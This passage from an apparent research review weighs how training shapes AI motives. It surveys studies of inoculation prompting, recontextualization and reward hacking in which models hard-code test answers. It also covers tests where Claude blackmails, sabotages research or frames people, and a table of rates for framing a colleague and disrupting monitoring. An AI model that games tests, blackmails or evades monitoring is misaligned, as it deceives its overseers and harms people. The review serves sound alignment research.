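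In the other paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model only on solutions to programming problems that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model later hard-coded less and solved more problems properly than when they didn't. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than it had before training.

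In general, prompts that were better at producing the bad behaviour before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. This supports the explanation from surprise, but none of the prompts made the programming model cheat before training, and they still worked. The method is also brittle. In an experiment on flattery, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" in one prompt made it much less effective.

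These results refute the crude framing, but both sides can explain inoculation, and Mallen and Shlegeris recommend it themselves. On their account, if a prompt asks for a cheat, a motive to follow instructions also leads to cheating, so rewarding the cheat no longer favours other motives over that one. On the chiselling view, the prompt determines which parts of the network are already active and therefore how each update changes them.

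### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both inoculation papers used fixed answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model produces its own. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in other settings. They also found that telling the models during training that cheating was allowed reduced this wider misbehavior.

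Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated parts of the work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They tested inoculation in six training runs, one for each version of the prompt. The model learned to cheat in all six, soonest when the prompt asked it to. But models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two important tests of wider misbehaviour. The low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much, as Golechha and colleagues agreed in a reply to a comment, and so does having only one run per prompt.

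In a related method, recontextualization, a model writes its answers under one prompt, the developers score them as usual, and the training update treats them as replies to a different prompt. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, tested this with rewards they knew were flawed, such as one that favoured flattery. The model exploited these rewards less when the update prompt was more permissive than the writing prompt. In one of these experiments, using the same prompt for both stages made the model exploit the reward more than it had before training, whether that prompt encouraged exploitation, discouraged it or didn't mention it.

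One of their results later became less convincing. With a lie detector that caught 70% of lies, recontextualization had made a model more honest. But the mismatch between prompts had also pushed many answers outside the range that GRPO uses for its updates, so the model learned from fewer answers. Random prompts with the same side effect worked about as well.

### Honest answers that teach cheating

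Swapping the prompts the other way can make a model cheat more, even if it trains only on honest answers. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so passing every test required writing a special case for that one. They told the model to pass the tests at any cost, and it cheated on 28% of the problems. They then discarded every cheating answer, checked the rest, and trained the model on these honest answers without that instruction. After training, it cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction during training, the model cheated less than before.

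Filtering out every cheating answer did not reduce the model's cheating, probably because of the reasoning the model had written before each answer. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. The final answers were honest, but training also taught the model to think about the tests without being asked.

Two larger models that already cheated a lot cheated less after training on the same data, but still more than copies trained with the instruction left in. So the honest answers had an effect, which the reasoning partly or wholly offset, depending on the model. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner used only 146 training examples and did not train on the answers without the reasoning, an obvious check that several readers asked for.

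Turner counts the result as a success for the chisel framing. It does show that training reinforces more than final answers. But the model's written reasoning is behaviour too, so someone who applied the selection framing to everything the model wrote could have expected the same result.

### Teaching Claude reasons

Developers also shape motives by training on text that describes how an AI should think. A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post called this the most promising approach and objected that it fitted their framework badly. Mallen and Shlegeris replied that a causal graph can include any process that strengthens patterns, with or without reward.

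Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training text. In their fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude could get what it wanted by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI always resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%.

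They then generated new responses to the same kind of story, with an added instruction that led the AI to discuss its values, and removed the instruction before training. The AI again resisted in every story, but this time the rate fell to about 3%. With more of these stories, about 85 million tokens in all, it fell to about 1%.

Three million tokens of quite different conversations, about one twenty-eighth as much text, worked equally well. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broad audit of its behaviour than the models trained on stories like the tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

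Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on stories like the tests and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such stories.

The stories with and without a discussion of values led to the same choice, so the choice alone can't explain the difference. But much of their wording also differed, and the better ones may have helped for reasons other than their ethics. The mixed results fit a kludge, in which a model learns to resist temptation in one type of story without learning anything more general. The causal graph allows for kludges, but we can't use it to predict which text will produce one.

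There is also good evidence that priors matter. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude misbehaved because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar dramatic scenario it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from earlier text. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

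### Changing the order or the random seed

If motives depend only on priors and rewards, training on the same things in a different order should produce the same motives. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on agents that learned one goal after another. Each goal combined two features. For example, an agent might learn to find a red ball and then a red cube. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, its new feature had much less influence on what the agents pursued than it did for agents whose first goal had been entirely different. In these cases, reversing the order of the goals changed what the agents pursued.

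The earlier calculation about help and approval shows why this could happen if we replace the two motives with responses to the shared feature and the new one. If earlier training has already raised the response to the shared feature to 1, the agent already does the right thing, so the loss is zero from the start and the response to the new feature stays at 0.

Language models also differ in ways that their behaviour doesn't reveal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that were equally good at following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving problems. The same further training changed them differently because they had been trained on different data late in pretraining. Someone who knew only how the models behaved and what the further training rewarded would not have predicted the difference.

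Other evidence suggests that the path matters less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) trained language models on harmful material, such as risky financial advice, using several learning schedules. The differences between runs shrank as the researchers tested each model on more samples, and how well a model fitted its training data mattered more than the schedule. But changing the schedule leaves the training material the same, so this is a weaker test than changing the order of that material.

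Random seeds determine the chance events in a training run. Golechha and colleagues ran reinforcement learning twice, with different seeds, on each of two open models that they had first taught about possible hacks:

| Model and seed | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, first seed | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, second seed | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
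| 32 billion parameters, first seed | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, second seed | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The gap between 65% and 39% is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, because even with only 100 trials per model, a gap that large would be very rare if both had the same underlying rate. For both models, the seed affected the kind of misbehaviour more than the average amount. But two seeds is a very small sample, and the researchers chose by hand which stage of each run to test.

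Forecasting is still possible when the result of training depends on a model's earlier state. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how similar various prompts were to the harmful training prompts, using the network's internal activity before the harmful training. In all twelve settings, the less similar a prompt was, the less likely it was to produce misbehaviour afterwards. So one could predict a good deal about where the misbehaviour would spread by examining the network first.

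### Which pattern gets the credit

A defender of the selection framing can say that training credits the pattern that produced a behaviour, not the behaviour alone. In Mallen and Shlegeris's account, reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that favoured a successful action. On this view, refusing blackmail on principle and refusing it by habit are different patterns, so it's no surprise that they generalise differently. Cheating on request and cheating unprompted are also different patterns.

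This reply is good but needs a correction. A commenter on the hacking experiment pointed out that the gradient doesn't identify which computation produced the answer. Training usually strengthens that computation anyway, because it is often the easiest one to strengthen. But in the inoculation papers, people supplied the answers, so no computation in the model needed to have produced them. In the hacking experiment, an instruction prompted the model to reason about tests, but the training prompts left that instruction out. The update had to make the reasoning more likely without the instruction, which would explain why the model later thought about tests unprompted.

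With this correction, credit goes to whatever patterns would most easily make the answer more likely in the training context. The selection framing is then consistent with inoculation, the honest answers that taught cheating, and Claude's reasons. So these experiments can't distinguish selection from chiselling, but they do rule out forecasts based only on final answers.

But forecasting with this reply requires knowing which patterns the network has at each stage of training and which of them a given prompt activates. Mallen and Shlegeris's graph describes a single episode of training and doesn't contain this information. Someone who gathered it for every stage would be tracing training update by update.

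Experiments that vary the order of training can still separate the two views, because the graph's forecast is the same for either order. The agents with two successive goals are evidence against that forecast, at least for simple goals and a limited amount of training. For language models, one could test the example of the subtle cheat directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a check for crude cheating from the start and the other with the check added later, until their rewards stopped rising. If both ended up cheating subtly, the graph's forecast would have been right, and the history would have affected only how long they took to get there. If one stayed honest, nobody could have predicted its motives from the rewards without knowing when the check began.
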